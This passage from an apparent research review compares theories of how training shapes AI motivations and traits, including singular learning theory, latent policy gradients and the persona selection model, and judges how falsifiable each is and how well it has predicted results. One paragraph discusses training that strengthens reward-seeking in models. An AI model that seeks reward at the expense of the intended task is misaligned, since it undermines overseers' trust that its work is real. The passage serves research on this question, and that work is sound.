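| Singular learning theory | Loss, $\lambda$ and amount of data | Which solution learning favours | Forecast rising complexity in a grid and shifts between two bracket rules | Indifference and exact optimality |
| Latent policy gradients | Sequence of training goals | Choices between new objects | Forecast two-stage agents' choices after fitting to one-stage agents | Indifference and no history |
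| Persona selection model | Pretraining prior and training responses | The Assistant's traits | Mostly explains earlier results; mixed results from documents about good and bad AIs | Indifference |
| Inverse constitution learning | Behaviour, explanations and internals | Which priority wins in a new conflict | None yet | Reliance on behaviour alone |

The behavioral selection model is mainly a way to organise hypotheses. It came before the o3 results and correctly allows for training to strengthen reward-seeking. But it would also have been compatible with no increase, since a mixture of narrow motivations can earn just as much reward. *Physics of RL* is easier to falsify. Its main hypothesis would be in doubt if researchers trained similar models on a few environments and on many, and reward-seeking grew no faster in the second group despite good transfer between tasks.

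Marks and colleagues support the persona selection model mostly with existing observations. The theory also suggests new experiments, such as training on stories about admirable AIs, but if that training failed, the reason could be that the theory is wrong or that the stories were poor or too few.

Latent policy gradients and singular learning theory have the best records of prediction. Using the first, Brown and Young predicted the choices of two-stage agents from those of one-stage agents. Using the second, Wang and Murfet predicted which way networks would shift when they changed the training data. Both tests used small systems in which the researchers could list the relevant features or rules beforehand. Applying either theory to a language model would require a comparable list of the goals the model might learn.
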